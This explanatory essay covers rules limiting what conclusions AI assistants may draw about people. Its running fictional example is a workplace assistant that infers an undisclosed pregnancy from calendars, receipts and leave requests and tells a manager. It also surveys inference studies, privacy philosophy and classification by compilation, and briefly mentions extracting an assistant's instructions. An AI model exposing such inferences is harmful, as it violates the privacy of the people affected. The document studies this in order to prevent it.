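# Rules on what an AI system may conclude, as distinct from what data it may see

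## Why limits on data do not limit conclusions

An inference policy is a rule on what conclusions a computer system may draw, as distinct from what data it may read. Rules on reading data, which security engineers call access control, are old and well developed. They set which files, records or fields each person or program may open. Inference policies are rarer, but interest in them has grown with assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write and answer questions). This is because such an assistant can read thousands of items in an organisation's systems, all with permission, and combine them to reach a conclusion that none of them contains.

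*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles such as payroll clerk, and attribute-based access control, which looks at attributes of the person, the object, the action and the surroundings. Both decide whether a program may perform a particular operation, such as reading a calendar, but not what it may then conclude from the calendar combined with everything else it has read. The paper lists limits on such combining among the main unresolved gaps in the control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling on other software).

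### A workplace assistant

In this fictional example, a company gives its managers an AI assistant that may read staff calendars, expense claims and leave requests in order to book meetings, check claims and plan cover for absences. In October one employee, Joan, is fourteen weeks pregnant and has told nobody at work. Her calendar shows private appointments on Thursday mornings, four weeks apart. Her expense claims include two taxi fares from a street beside a hospital, both on those Thursdays, and the cancellation fee for a flight to a trade fair in February. In her leave requests, she asks for several half-days and asks whether unused holiday carries over past the spring. Her manager asks the assistant who should lead a project that starts in March. The assistant recommends a colleague and explains that Joan is probably pregnant and will be away, although none of the records it read refers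 to a pregnancy.

The assistant combined its input with general knowledge about how often pregnant women have check-ups and when they stop flying, and inferred something the input does not state. It also relied on aggregation, which means combining items that are harmless individually into a result that is not. People who handle classified documents call this the mosaic effect. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved in the general case, since a system may have permission to read each item and still produce something that no single item would expose.

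A ban on the word "pregnant" would achieve little. The assistant could still rank staff by expected availability in spring, and Joan would come last for the same reason as before. Availability would then be a proxy, a permitted fact that correlates with a restricted one closely enough to stand in for it. Even if the assistant writes only that Joan may be away from March, a manager who remembers that she refused wine at a team dinner could infer that she is pregnant. The company cannot control this background knowledge, which is whatever the recipient of an answer already knows and can combine with it.

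An AI system can hold the same fact in three ways. The fact can be stored, as when a personnel file contains the entry "maternity leave from 10 March", and access control can lock that file. The user can state it, as when Joan asks the assistant to move a meeting because she has an antenatal scan. Or the system may have inferred it, in which case there was never a file to lock or a remark to treat as confidential. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe the step from statement to inference as two hops. A system first extracts explicit facts from a user's messages, which products such as ChatGPT keep as "memories", and then derives further attributes from those facts. In their example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her position, her relationship with her manager or the nature of her illness,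 but a model can plausibly infer all three. Her request contains very little information on these points, so the inferences rest mostly on the model's general knowledge about workplaces.

The difference between a guess and a recorded fact is easy to lose. If an assistant guesses that Joan is pregnant and saves the note "Joan: pregnant, due April", the next program to read the note may be unable to tell that it began as a guess.

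### Taking sources away

The obvious remedy is to withdraw one of the sources. Some invented numbers show why this does so little. Suppose that 3% of comparable employees are pregnant at any time. Suppose also that Joan's calendar pattern is 12 times as likely for a pregnant employee as for anyone else, her expense pattern 8 times and her leave pattern 10 times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by these ratios, provided the three patterns are independent once one knows whether the person is pregnant:

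(3 / 97) × 12 × 8 × 10 ≈ 29.7

Odds of 29.7 to 1 amount to a probability of about 97%. The probability falls to 71% without the calendar, 79% without the expense claims, and 75% without the leave requests. A manager planning a project would probably act on any of these figures. With only one source, the estimate is between 20% and 27%, still well above the 3% base rate. Real sources are not independent, since one hospital visit can leave a trace in both the calendar and the expense claims. This overlap lowers the combined figure, but it also makes each source a partial copy of the others, so losing one matters even less.

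Withdrawing the assistant's access to calendars, claims and leave requests prevents it from concluding that someone is pregnant, at least until it finds evidence in a fourth source. It also stops the assistant from doing its job, because it needs those same records to schedule meetings, check claims and plan cover.

A more careful remedy would let the assistant fetch only what each task needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agents do this, using 1,182 invented cases. One of the seven lapses it looked for is an agent retrieving itemised purchases it doesn't need and inferring a pregnancy from them. For cases of this type, it lists the evidence retrieved separately from the conclusion it supports, because either can reveal a lapse. All ten agents fetched data beyond the task, in 7% to 52% of cases. Requesting less data would help in these cases, because Zhang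 and colleagues built each one so that a narrower request would also complete the task. But the question Joan's manager asked, about who can lead a project in March, has no obvious narrower version, because the answer depends on calendars and leave.

### Evidence from shops and from text

The best-known case of inferring pregnancy from harmless records predates language models. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article, describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, studied what women on the company's baby-shower registry had bought as their due dates approached. He used purchases of about 25 products together, including unscented lotion, mineral supplements and extra-large bags of cotton balls, to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. About a year later, according to Duhigg, a man complained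 at a Target near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was still at school, was getting coupons for baby clothes and cots. He apologised some days later, having learned that she was pregnant.

It is unclear how much the story proves, because it rests on this one press account, and the part about the father comes from an employee whom Duhigg does not name. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify them. The scoring project has somewhat firmer support than the anecdote. In KDnuggets' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (2014), the person who alerted Duhigg to the subject recalls sending him to an online video of a talk by Pole. Even if every detail is true, one correct prediction would not show how often the score was wrong.

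A general language model can infer personal facts without the trained statistician, registry of known pregnancies and single-purpose model that Target needed. Staab, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They read 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes of the writers, including age, sex, location, income and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and asked for guesses. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three. In one of their illustrations, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. The inference required hardly any aggregation because it relied on a single remark.

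The 85.5% is probably inflated, because the researchers labelled the profiles themselves without confirmation from the writers, and took the comments from forums chosen as likely to contain personal details. Neither problem does much to weaken the result that matters most for Joan's case, which comes from a test on anonymised comments. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to replace the places, names, dates, ages and organisations it detected, then ran GPT-4 again. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without its place names. Across the attributes they retested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points where the labellers had found the answer easiest to identify, but by only 14 on a harder grade that took more reasoning. Removing details works much less well on what a reader can infer than on what people state. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports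 the same weakness in tools that clean up text before a user sends it to a chatbot. These tools catch the name of a city but leave in the landmark that identifies it.

In a later study, *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models infer twelve attributes, including health and religious belief, from the posts and images of more than 500 synthetic social media users. The models were faster and more accurate than human investigators, though the comparison deserves some caution because synthetic profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones. Research on this kind of inference is still limited. Most studies of privacy in language models have examined the risk that a model repeats personal data from its training texts, and *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reported that 5.8% of published work addressed indirect inference of personal attributes.

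### The smartphone study of 2026

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, September 2026) used people's real data and had those people judge the results. The researchers built an app called PRIVA-SEE, which requests permissions that popular social media apps also request: contacts, location, photos, calendar and, on iPhones, reminders. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, paid them $15 each and had them install the app on their own phones. The app uploaded at most 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, 5,000 contacts, the current location and ten photos, favouring screenshots and photos in folders with names like "private". Two openly available Llama models, one for text and one for images, then drew conclusions from each source about politics, relationships, medical diagnoses and habits. A further step picked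 five conclusions per person that seemed sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Participants rated each conclusion for accuracy and for their own comfort with it, then rated the model's stated reasons the same way.

The 465 people who finished the study saw about 2,300 conclusions in total. Of these, 8.5% concerned medical conditions, 2.6% mental health and 0.3% reproductive health. Participants rated all the conclusions as follows.

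| Participants' rating | Share of conclusions |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

These ratings cover every subject from home location to religion, so they do not show how often the health conclusions were right. Some of the health conclusions also required little inference. One calendar entry read "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and the model concluded that the owner takes Concerta for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a short step for anyone who knows the drug. The model also concluded that the owner was seeking ongoing mental health treatment, which barely goes beyond the frequent calendar entries for counselling and psychiatrist appointments. And because the prompts asked for sensitive conclusions, the percentages show what a company could get by looking for them, not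 how often an assistant would volunteer them during ordinary work.

Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound, since they used off-the-shelf models, few photos and about three minutes of computing per person. That seems mostly reasonable, but a third of the inaccuracies were wrong assumptions about income, and better models may not fix all of those, because a low-wage tenant in a rich district looks rich in location data.

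One entry in the study is similar to Joan's situation. A participant's calendar held an event consisting of a name and the word "Ultrasound", and the model inferred a pregnancy, which the participant summed up as "my sister in law is pregnant". The sister-in-law had not installed the app or agreed to anything. The participant had granted access to the calendar, and the phone had enforced that permission correctly, but there was no setting for what an app might conclude from the calendar about its owner or anyone else. Radway and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that AI model providers expressly forbid the use of their models for privacy-invasive inferences.

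### A rule on the conclusion

That proposal is a simple inference policy. A fuller one states which conclusions a system may form, keep, state or act on, and what happens when it reaches a restricted one. For Joan's employer, it might let the assistant use calendars, claims and leave requests to plan cover. But unless an employee has announced a pregnancy, the assistant could not tell a manager that she is pregnant or let a pregnancy estimate affect a recommendation. The policy has to cover recommendations because a system can act on a conclusion without stating it. In Duhigg's account, Target noticed that some women reacted badly to baby coupons, so it began to print them beside advertisements for lawn mowers, which hid the conclusion while the company kept using it.

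Such a rule is easier to write than to apply, and the first difficulty is defining what is sensitive. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that it becomes nearly impossible to say which data deserve special protection when ordinary data so readily yield sensitive facts. A rule on conclusions spares the company from classifying cotton balls and taxi receipts, but the company must still decide whether the rule covers "Joan may be away from March". A list of protected subjects such as health, which many privacy laws contain, does not settle that. Enforcement is also difficult because the system can act on a conclusion without stating it, for example by ranking staff by availability. Where the company cannot settle a case automatically, it can flag the output, which means holding or recording it because it may contain a sensitive conclusion, and pass it to a person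 for review. To judge whether the passage reveals something sensitive, the reviewer must read a claim about Joan's pregnancy that may be false and that she has chosen not to share with anyone at work.

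## What a rule on conclusions has to specify

An instruction such as "do not infer that anyone is pregnant" is too vague for Joan's employer to enforce. It doesn't specify whether Joan herself may hear the conclusion, whether a 20% guess counts, or what should happen to a note the assistant has already saved. To settle these points, an inference policy needs at least seven fields: the conclusion it covers, the person the conclusion is about, the purpose of the task, the recipient, the confidence at which the rule applies, the stage it governs, and the consequence. A full rule for the workplace assistant might look like this.

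| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | An employee is pregnant or will soon take maternity leave |
| Person | Any employee who has not told the personnel department of a pregnancy |
| Purpose | Planning cover, assigning projects and assessing performance |
| Recipient | Line managers, and any program that reports to them |
| Confidence | An estimated probability of 10% or more |
| Stage | Keeping the conclusion, stating it and acting on it |
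| Consequence | Block any statement or stored note; flag any recommendation that seems to rest on the conclusion |

The first four fields have a precedent in philosophy. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) summarises those norms as depending on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the principles under which the sender passes it on. An inferred fact fits this scheme awkwardly because nobody sent it. Joan sent a taxi receipt to the accounts department, and the assistant inferred the pregnancy. A rule on conclusions therefore also needs a confidence level and a stage, which a rule on passing on recorded facts mostly doesn't need.

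### Changing one field at a time

Suppose the company shortens the first entry to "an employee is pregnant". The assistant may then tell the manager that Joan will probably be on leave from the spring, and the manager will infer that she is pregnant. If the company instead widens the entry to any long absence, the assistant can no longer plan cover for a colleague who has booked a sabbatical.

The entry for the person protects only employees, so the assistant could use his wife's scans in Martin's calendar to tell a manager that Martin, Joan's colleague, will want time off in May. Changing "employee" to "anyone whom the records mention" would protect Martin's wife as well. The exemption for announced pregnancies is also too broad. Once Joan tells the personnel department, the assistant may tell her manager, even if she wanted to put that off. The exemption should apply only if she has told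 the recipient.

The rule does not cover safety planning, so an assistant drawing up a rota for work with solvents could tell the manager that Joan is probably pregnant. If the company adds safety planning to the purposes the rule covers, the assistant must say nothing, even though a warning might protect the pregnancy. The company could solve this by changing the recipient for that purpose, so that the assistant could privately remind Joan about the solvents without telling the manager. The recipient field should also cover programs. Otherwise, the assistant could pass the conclusion to a scheduling tool, which could then show it to the manager.

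The confidence field is less intuitive, because a high threshold lets through the conclusions that are most likely to be false. On the invented figures for Joan, a threshold of 10% catches even an estimate from a single source, while one of 90% catches only the estimate from all three sources together. With the 90% threshold, an assistant without access to the expense claims could tell the manager that there is a 79% chance of a pregnancy. A threshold below 3% would be no better, since it would catch a remark about any employee picked at random. Any threshold also requires the assistant to put a number on its confidence. "Joan may be expecting" contains no number, and a percentage that a language model supplies on request may not match how often such guesses are right.

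The company has four main options for the consequence. It can allow the statement, perhaps on condition that Joan agrees. It can have the assistant weaken it to something like "Joan's availability in spring is uncertain", but a manager who remembers the refused wine would learn nearly as much from that. It can flag the output, but then a reviewer learns about the possible pregnancy even though the manager doesn't. Or it can block the output, but if the assistant refuses only when it has inferred a possible pregnancy, the refusal is itself a clue.

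### From forming a conclusion to acting on it

A system can form a conclusion, keep it, state it or pass it on, and act on it. Monteiro and colleagues similarly distinguish generation, retention and transmission. The example rule adds acting on the conclusion.

A ban on forming a conclusion is hard to define for a language model, though it seems the strongest rule because a conclusion that never exists cannot leak. The ban was easy to define for older systems. A program calculated Target's pregnancy score, so the company could have complied by not running that program. A language model has no such separate step. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the sentence "Joan is probably pregnant" might appear only there. It is unclear whether that should count as forming the conclusion, especially if the model then rejects the idea. The model may even have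 to write the sentence to comply with the policy, because checking a draft for hints of a pregnancy involves asking whether the evidence points to one.

A model may also form a conclusion without putting it into words. A language model computes its answer by repeated arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and a pattern of Thursday appointments can lower Joan's place in a ranking without any text explaining why. Those numbers may include a quantity that rises and falls with the evidence for a pregnancy, or the appointments may lower her rank without any inference about pregnancy. The answer would read the same either way. An auditor could delete the appointments and repeat the request, but a change in the ranking would prove little, because regular absences are a legitimate reason to doubt someone's availability. A ban on forming conclusions would also need a threshold, because anyone who knows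 that 3% of comparable employees are pregnant already has a weak conclusion about each of them. It is hard to apply a threshold to something the model never expressed. For these reasons, the example rule does not cover forming conclusions.

A ban on keeping conclusions is easier to check, because memories, notes and logs are files that an auditor can search. Colorado's privacy rules require companies to delete some sensitive inferences soon after use. But the ban achieves less, because as long as the assistant can read the calendar, the claims and the leave requests, it can reach the same conclusion at the next request. Deletion mainly stops a guess from later being treated as fact and used in unrelated tasks. The company also has to check its own safeguards, since a log entry such as "withheld: suggests Joan is pregnant" is a stored conclusion.

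Statements are the easiest to check, because a person or a program can read the text before it goes out. The company also needs a ban on acting, because the assistant could still rank Joan last without stating its conclusion, but that ban is harder to verify. The company has a record of the recommendation but not of its grounds, and a model's written reasoning may omit the evidence that changed the ranking. After a few years, the company could compare how employees fared in the months before they announced a pregnancy, but most firms would have too few cases to tell.

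### Eighteen users and their own histories

People seem to care about these distinctions. Monteiro's team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge what a model could infer from their past conversations. The team's tool, the Reflective Layer, took up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations and up to four messages from each. A small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, turned the resulting 3,746 messages into 9,973 factual observations. A stronger one, GPT-5.1 Chat, combined these into 7,395 inferences and gave each a confidence level. The researchers give the example of inferring that someone earns between $180,000 and $250,000 from the observation that they work as a software engineer at Google. The stronger model also scored each inference for sensitivity, after reasoning about the type of information, the social setting, whether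 the user would expect the inference, and the harm that disclosure could do.

In a tool like this, forming a conclusion is visible because the program saves each inference as a separate record, with links to the messages it is based on. A ban on forming certain conclusions could forbid the records that would contain them.

Each participant picked one inference from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive of the remaining inferences in each category. The total was 215 rather than 216 because the tool had produced only one inference about relationships for one participant. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise, comfort and whether it captured something meaningful about them. They also rated their comfort with three possible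 uses of each inference, then gave an interview and sketched the boundaries they would want.

The 18 participants were generally more interested than upset. Their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5. On a questionnaire about their feelings afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.33, "upset" 1.67 and "afraid" 1.72. One participant compared the tool to a journal. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

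Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool had treated a detail from a job description that one participant pasted into a chat as a fact about that participant, and another's one-off request as a habit. Participants were also uncomfortable with some accurate inferences that did not fit what they expected the system to know or do. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, they saw little value in the system knowing 23 and were uncomfortable with 15, including one that touched on gender identity and others that exposed unpublished research. Surprise made a large difference. Intrusive inferences averaged 1.74 for comfort when they were surprising and 3.17 when people had expected them. It is slightly worrying that an employer might therefore reduce some of the discomfort by telling staff what an assistant can work out, without preventing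 any of the inferences.

The recipient mattered more than anything else in the ratings of possible uses. Average comfort, again out of 5, was as follows.

| Recipient and use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to personalise actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

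Even the nine participants who reported strong general concern about privacy averaged 3.56 for the platform. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. They were more comfortable with the platform using an inference when they found it useful, but usefulness did not affect their comfort with advertisers using it. These results support a separate recipient field, though the study cannot fully isolate the effect of recipient from that of purpose, because each question tied one recipient to one use. The figures for third-party tools are especially uncertain because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and one asked what the term meant.

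The interviews also point to two fields that the example rule lacks. One is an expiry date, since some participants wanted an inference to lapse with the chat that produced it. The other is the evidence an inference may rest on. Participants objected when the tool inferred a lasting trait from a single mention. A confidence threshold may not prevent this, because a model can assign high confidence to an inference from one remark. Participants also resisted inferences from material they had supplied only to get a task done. Joan's taxi receipts are an example of such material, since she submitted them to get her money back.

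Monteiro and colleagues recommend different controls at each stage. Users would accept or reject an inference when the system forms it. While the system keeps it, they could correct it, restrict it or let it expire. They would also approve each recipient and purpose before the system shares it. The researchers admit that so many requests for approval could become an intolerable burden. They also advise against banning whole categories of inference, because comfort varied widely within each one.

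The sample is too small and unusual to apply these percentages to a workforce. Even if the 18 participants had been drawn at random, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share from about 55% to 91%. They were volunteers aged 18 to 54, 15 of whom used language models daily, and people who find this kind of analysis alarming probably don't upload their chat history for it. The 215 ratings come in clusters of about twelve per person, so they carry less information than 215 independent ratings would. The rated inferences are 3% of those the tool produced, and half were chosen because they stood out and half because they scored as sensitive, so the averages do not describe a typical inference. The tool also doesn't show what ChatGPT itself infers or retains. The most important gap for Joan's case is that no question was about an employer, because her manager, unlike an advertiser, can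 take a project away from her.

### Whether the inference itself is a wrong

The participants were uneasy mostly about where an inference might go, and less about its existence. Philosophers disagree about whether this should be the main objection. Rumbold and Wilson begin with Samaritans Radar, an app that a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned public posts on Twitter and alerted subscribers when someone they followed seemed to be in distress. The charity argued that privacy was not an issue because all the data was public, but it withdrew the app after nine days, following a public outcry.

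The charity's defence resembles the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 position that someone who leaves a private picture where others can see it, even by accident, has waived the right to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. They imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research, unaware that a specialist could detect a rare disorder in it. Brian, a researcher, detects it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that he violates her right to privacy because she never meant to disclose the disorder, even though she published the data herself. They also accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deliberately deduced her condition from her anecdotes, he would infringe her right even if he told no one.

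They limit this duty in several ways. People have no duty to avoid a conclusion they cannot help drawing, though they may still have a duty not to repeat it. Other considerations can justify an infringement, as when relatives who want to support a sister share the news that she has lost her job. The duty covers only what one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. It does not cover judgements of character, so it applies to "Joan is pregnant" but not to "Joan is unwise".

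This view supports banning the assistant from forming the conclusion wherever it can avoid doing so. The company has good reason to think that an employee who hasn't mentioned a pregnancy wants to keep it private. If a model cannot answer a permitted question without in some sense drawing the conclusion, the duty applies to the later stages instead.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the opposite view, called the Inference Principle, that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim all about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of such trucks mostly vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones had wanted to keep his politics private, but Mainz sees no violation, because Jones volunteered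 the facts about the truck, Tim obtained the statistics properly, and, on this view, a series of unobjectionable steps cannot lead to an objectionable result. Mainz compares the principle to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which any distribution of goods that arises from a just one by just steps is itself just.

Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's position leads to absurdities. If Tim already knew the link between trucks and voting, and knew he could not help drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drove home, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones started talking. The position also implies that merely having a thought can violate someone's rights, which many philosophers reject. Mainz accepts that Facebook may act wrongly if it infers people's politics and uses the result to manipulate their votes, but argues that the wrong lies in the use. An inference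 policy based on this view would govern how a company obtains records and what it does with its conclusions, but not whether it may form them.

Mainz's objections seem much weaker against software than against people. A company can decide not to run an analysis without anyone blocking their ears or losing any freedom of thought. Mainz points out that a computer makes the inference in the truck example, so the case for machines has to rest mainly on the legitimacy of the steps. But the dispute is over whether running the analysis is a legitimate step. Mainz also leaves open what counts as obtaining information legitimately. He allows that someone who asks for facts in order to draw a conclusion the other person doesn't foresee may have obtained them by deception, in which case the principle does not apply. One could argue similarly that a staffing assistant does not legitimately possess the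 receipts Joan submitted for repayment. If so, the Inference Principle does not justify its guess about her due date.

*Don't Look* (Munch 2021), a dissertation, takes a third position, accepting Rumbold and Wilson's conclusion but finding their argument incomplete. Munch thinks earlier arguments overlooked that statistical evidence usually supports only a degree of confidence, whereas seeing or hearing something can justify outright belief. Munch takes the usual explanations of why it is wrong to X-ray someone's safe and asks whether they also apply to predicting what is in it. One explanation is the risk that someone will misuse the information. That risk exists even without certainty, since a manager who is 90% sure of a pregnancy can pass Joan over as easily as one who has seen the scan. Munch uses the term "credal privacy" for privacy about how confident others are. The idea supports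 limits on forming merely probable conclusions, with the threshold set at the confidence on which people would act, which may be well below what they would need to claim knowledge. Munch even suggests that people sometimes have a duty to suspend judgement about others' private affairs, but concedes that this depends on disputed claims about how far people control their beliefs.

Munch's later paper, *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, locates the wrong earlier still, in the search for an answer. It argues that every act that violates the right to privacy can be described as inquiry, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps towards it. A person can violate the right without learning a single fact, for example by hiding a camera in someone's house and never watching the footage, or by reading a friend's diary and misunderstanding all of it. Buying an X-ray device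 with the intention of spying is not yet a violation, because the inquiry starts only when the buyer uses it. Munch claims only that inquiry is necessary for a violation, so plenty of inquiry into other people remains innocent.

For AI systems this may be the most practical of the four positions, because a search leaves traces. A log would record the question "Which of my staff might be pregnant?", but it may not show what a model inferred before recommending a project leader. A rule against searching would also cover mistaken guesses, which matters because Joan could lose the project over a false belief that she is pregnant as well as a true one. But the rule would not have stopped the assistant in October, because Joan's manager asked who should lead a project in March and nobody set out to learn about a pregnancy. Munch considers a comparable case, in which a man playing with an X-ray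 machine accidentally sees into a neighbour's house, and answers that the account can extend to careless acts that would serve an inquiry if done deliberately. An inference policy with that extension would cover the assistant's answer about the March project, but the company would again have to establish what the model had concluded before it answered.

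## Deciding which conclusions are sensitive

The rule for Joan's employer restricts one conclusion, that an employee is pregnant or will soon take maternity leave. The same assistant could work out that someone is ill, in debt or applying for jobs elsewhere, or that the company itself is for sale. Somebody has to decide which of these conclusions the rule should cover. The company could copy a list of protected attributes from privacy law, or list particular links between facts, as governments do with military secrets. It could follow the norms of the setting in which people supplied the information. Or it could do without a list and require anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about a person to justify it.

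### Lists of attributes

Many privacy laws give extra protection to some kinds of personal data. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) lists the usual ones: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sexual orientation and sex life, and biometric and genetic data. An inference policy could adopt this list and forbid the assistant to tell a manager anything in these categories.

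Pregnancy is a matter of health, so the list protects Joan. It also covers Martin's hay fever, which he mentions to everyone, but not his application to a competitor, which he would rather hide. Solove calls the categories arbitrary and finds no coherent theory behind them. Legislators have mostly responded by adding entries, and Tech Policy Press' *The Expanding Scope of “Sensitive Data” Across US State Privacy Laws* describes a trend towards broader definitions. One recent addition is neural data, or readings from the nervous system. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) objects that many of the new definitions cover only the central nervous system, although other bodily data also support inferences about someone's mind. Under such a definition, the law would cover a headset's recordings of brain activity but might not cover a watch's pulse readings, even if a company used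 both to guess who was under stress.

Solove's October 2026 essay objects that sensitive facts are easy to infer from ordinary data, and a longer list would not meet that objection. The essay cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred health, religion, politics, income and much else, and gives everyday examples such as guessing religion from food and clothing. This leaves lawmakers with two bad options. If they count data as sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive fact from them, then Joan's taxi receipts are health data, and so is nearly everything else a company holds. If they count only data that state the fact, the receipts are unprotected and the list misses most of the cases that matter.

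Solove reports that researchers inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy, party affiliation with 85% and race with 95%. Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who published these figures in 2013, scored their model on pairs of people. Given one drug user and one non-user, it picked out the user 65% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the drug-use figure is less impressive than it looks, and the model could not reliably identify drug users. The "almost any data" claim seems to hold much better for some attributes than for others.

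Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, go further and dispute the premise, which they call "everything from everything". They use "privacy nihilism" for the decision to give up categories of data because of it. They argue that much of the evidence for the premise comes from "conceptual overfitting", in which developers fit a complicated idea to whatever data are easy to get. One of their examples is a well-known study of depression. Its researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their scores, and looked for differences in the colours of their Instagram photos. Clinicians treat such a questionnaire as one piece of evidence beside examinations, medical history and interviews. Engelmann and Nissenbaum therefore argue that a model trained this way has learned a correlation between colours and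 questionnaire scores, which falls well short of detecting depression.

This reply works well against inferring depression from photo colours. It works less well in Joan's case, because anyone can explain why antenatal check-ups and cancelled flights are evidence of pregnancy. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also do not defend the lists as they stand. They accept that AI inferences undermine any rule based only on the type of data, and would keep type as one consideration among several.

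An inference policy avoids this dilemma at first because it classifies conclusions rather than receipts. But the same problem arises again when the assistant says something close to the listed attribute without naming it.

### Proxies and attributes nobody names

Suppose the company trains a ranking tool on records of which past project leaders stayed to the end. The tool gives low scores to people with repeated half-days and cancelled flights, because such people have tended to leave midway. Although the tool has no field for pregnancy and was not designed to detect it, it may treat pregnant employees much as it would if it had identified them.

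Whether the "pregnancy" entry on a list covers this tool depends on what the entry is meant to prevent. In a hypothetical company, 30 of the 1,000 employees are pregnant, and the tool might attach two labels to people.

| | "Unlikely to be available in March" | "Avoid for long projects" |
|---|---|---|
| People with the label | 60 | 300 |
| Pregnant employees among them | 27 | 27 |
| Chance that a labelled person is pregnant | 45% | 9% |
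| Share of pregnant employees with the label | 90% | 90% |
| Share of other employees with the label | 3% | 28% |

If a manager sees "unlikely to be available in March" beside Joan's name, the chance that she is pregnant goes from 3% to 45%. "Avoid for long projects" would raise it only to 9%, below the 10% threshold in the example rule. But that label would exclude nine in ten pregnant employees from long projects, compared with fewer than three in ten other employees. A proxy can therefore reveal something about one person, or it can disadvantage a group while revealing little about anyone in it. A policy that lists only "pregnancy" doesn't specify which of these it restricts, so the company would need a separate entry for each.

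Adding every proxy to the list would bring back Solove's dilemma in full. Availability, punctuality, travel and workload all correlate to some degree with pregnancy, and also with illness, religion and having small children. The company would have to set a numerical limit on the correlation it will tolerate, which the attribute list was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Lists of secret links

Governments have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because enemies can also put harmless facts together. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows classification by compilation, in which American officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items. The collection must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals. That association must itself qualify for classification, which requires that an official be able to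 identify or describe the damage to national security that its disclosure could cause.

Agencies write classification guides to tell their staff which facts are secret and at what level. A guide can make the link between two facts secret even when neither fact is secret on its own, as an invented extract shows.

| Fact | Level |
|---|---|
| The air force has a programme called Heron | Unclassified |
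| Bellweather Ltd makes infrared sensors | Unclassified |
| Bellweather Ltd works on Heron | Secret |

Anyone who learns the last fact can infer that Heron probably uses infrared sensors. Staff may still discuss the programme and the company, as long as they never connect the two. This rule is much more precise than a ban on a whole subject, and a program can check a text for the two names fairly easily.

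Joan's employer could write similar entries. One could let the assistant read calendars and expense claims but forbid it to combine an employee's recurring appointments with journeys to a hospital in an answer to a manager. That would stop part of what happened in October, but the assistant could still combine the cancelled flight with the question about carrying over holiday, unless whoever wrote the guide had thought of that too. With 40 kinds of record there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so nobody is going to review them all. Whoever picks the dangerous ones must know what an outsider could infer from them. Writing the Heron entry requires an understanding of sensors, and writing an entry on appointments requires knowing how often pregnant women have check-ups. The US Department of Energy, which looks after nuclear secrets, therefore requires the people who apply its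 guides to be competent in the subject matter.

A list of links can also give away what it protects. The third line of the Heron guide states the secret, and agencies classify many of their guides for this reason. A company that wants to hide its own sale has the same problem. If the assistant's instructions say never to mention Bellweather together with the finance director's travel, any employee who gets the assistant to repeat its instructions learns the buyer's name. Entries about kinds of people are safer, because knowing that the company restricts conclusions about pregnancy reveals nothing about Joan.

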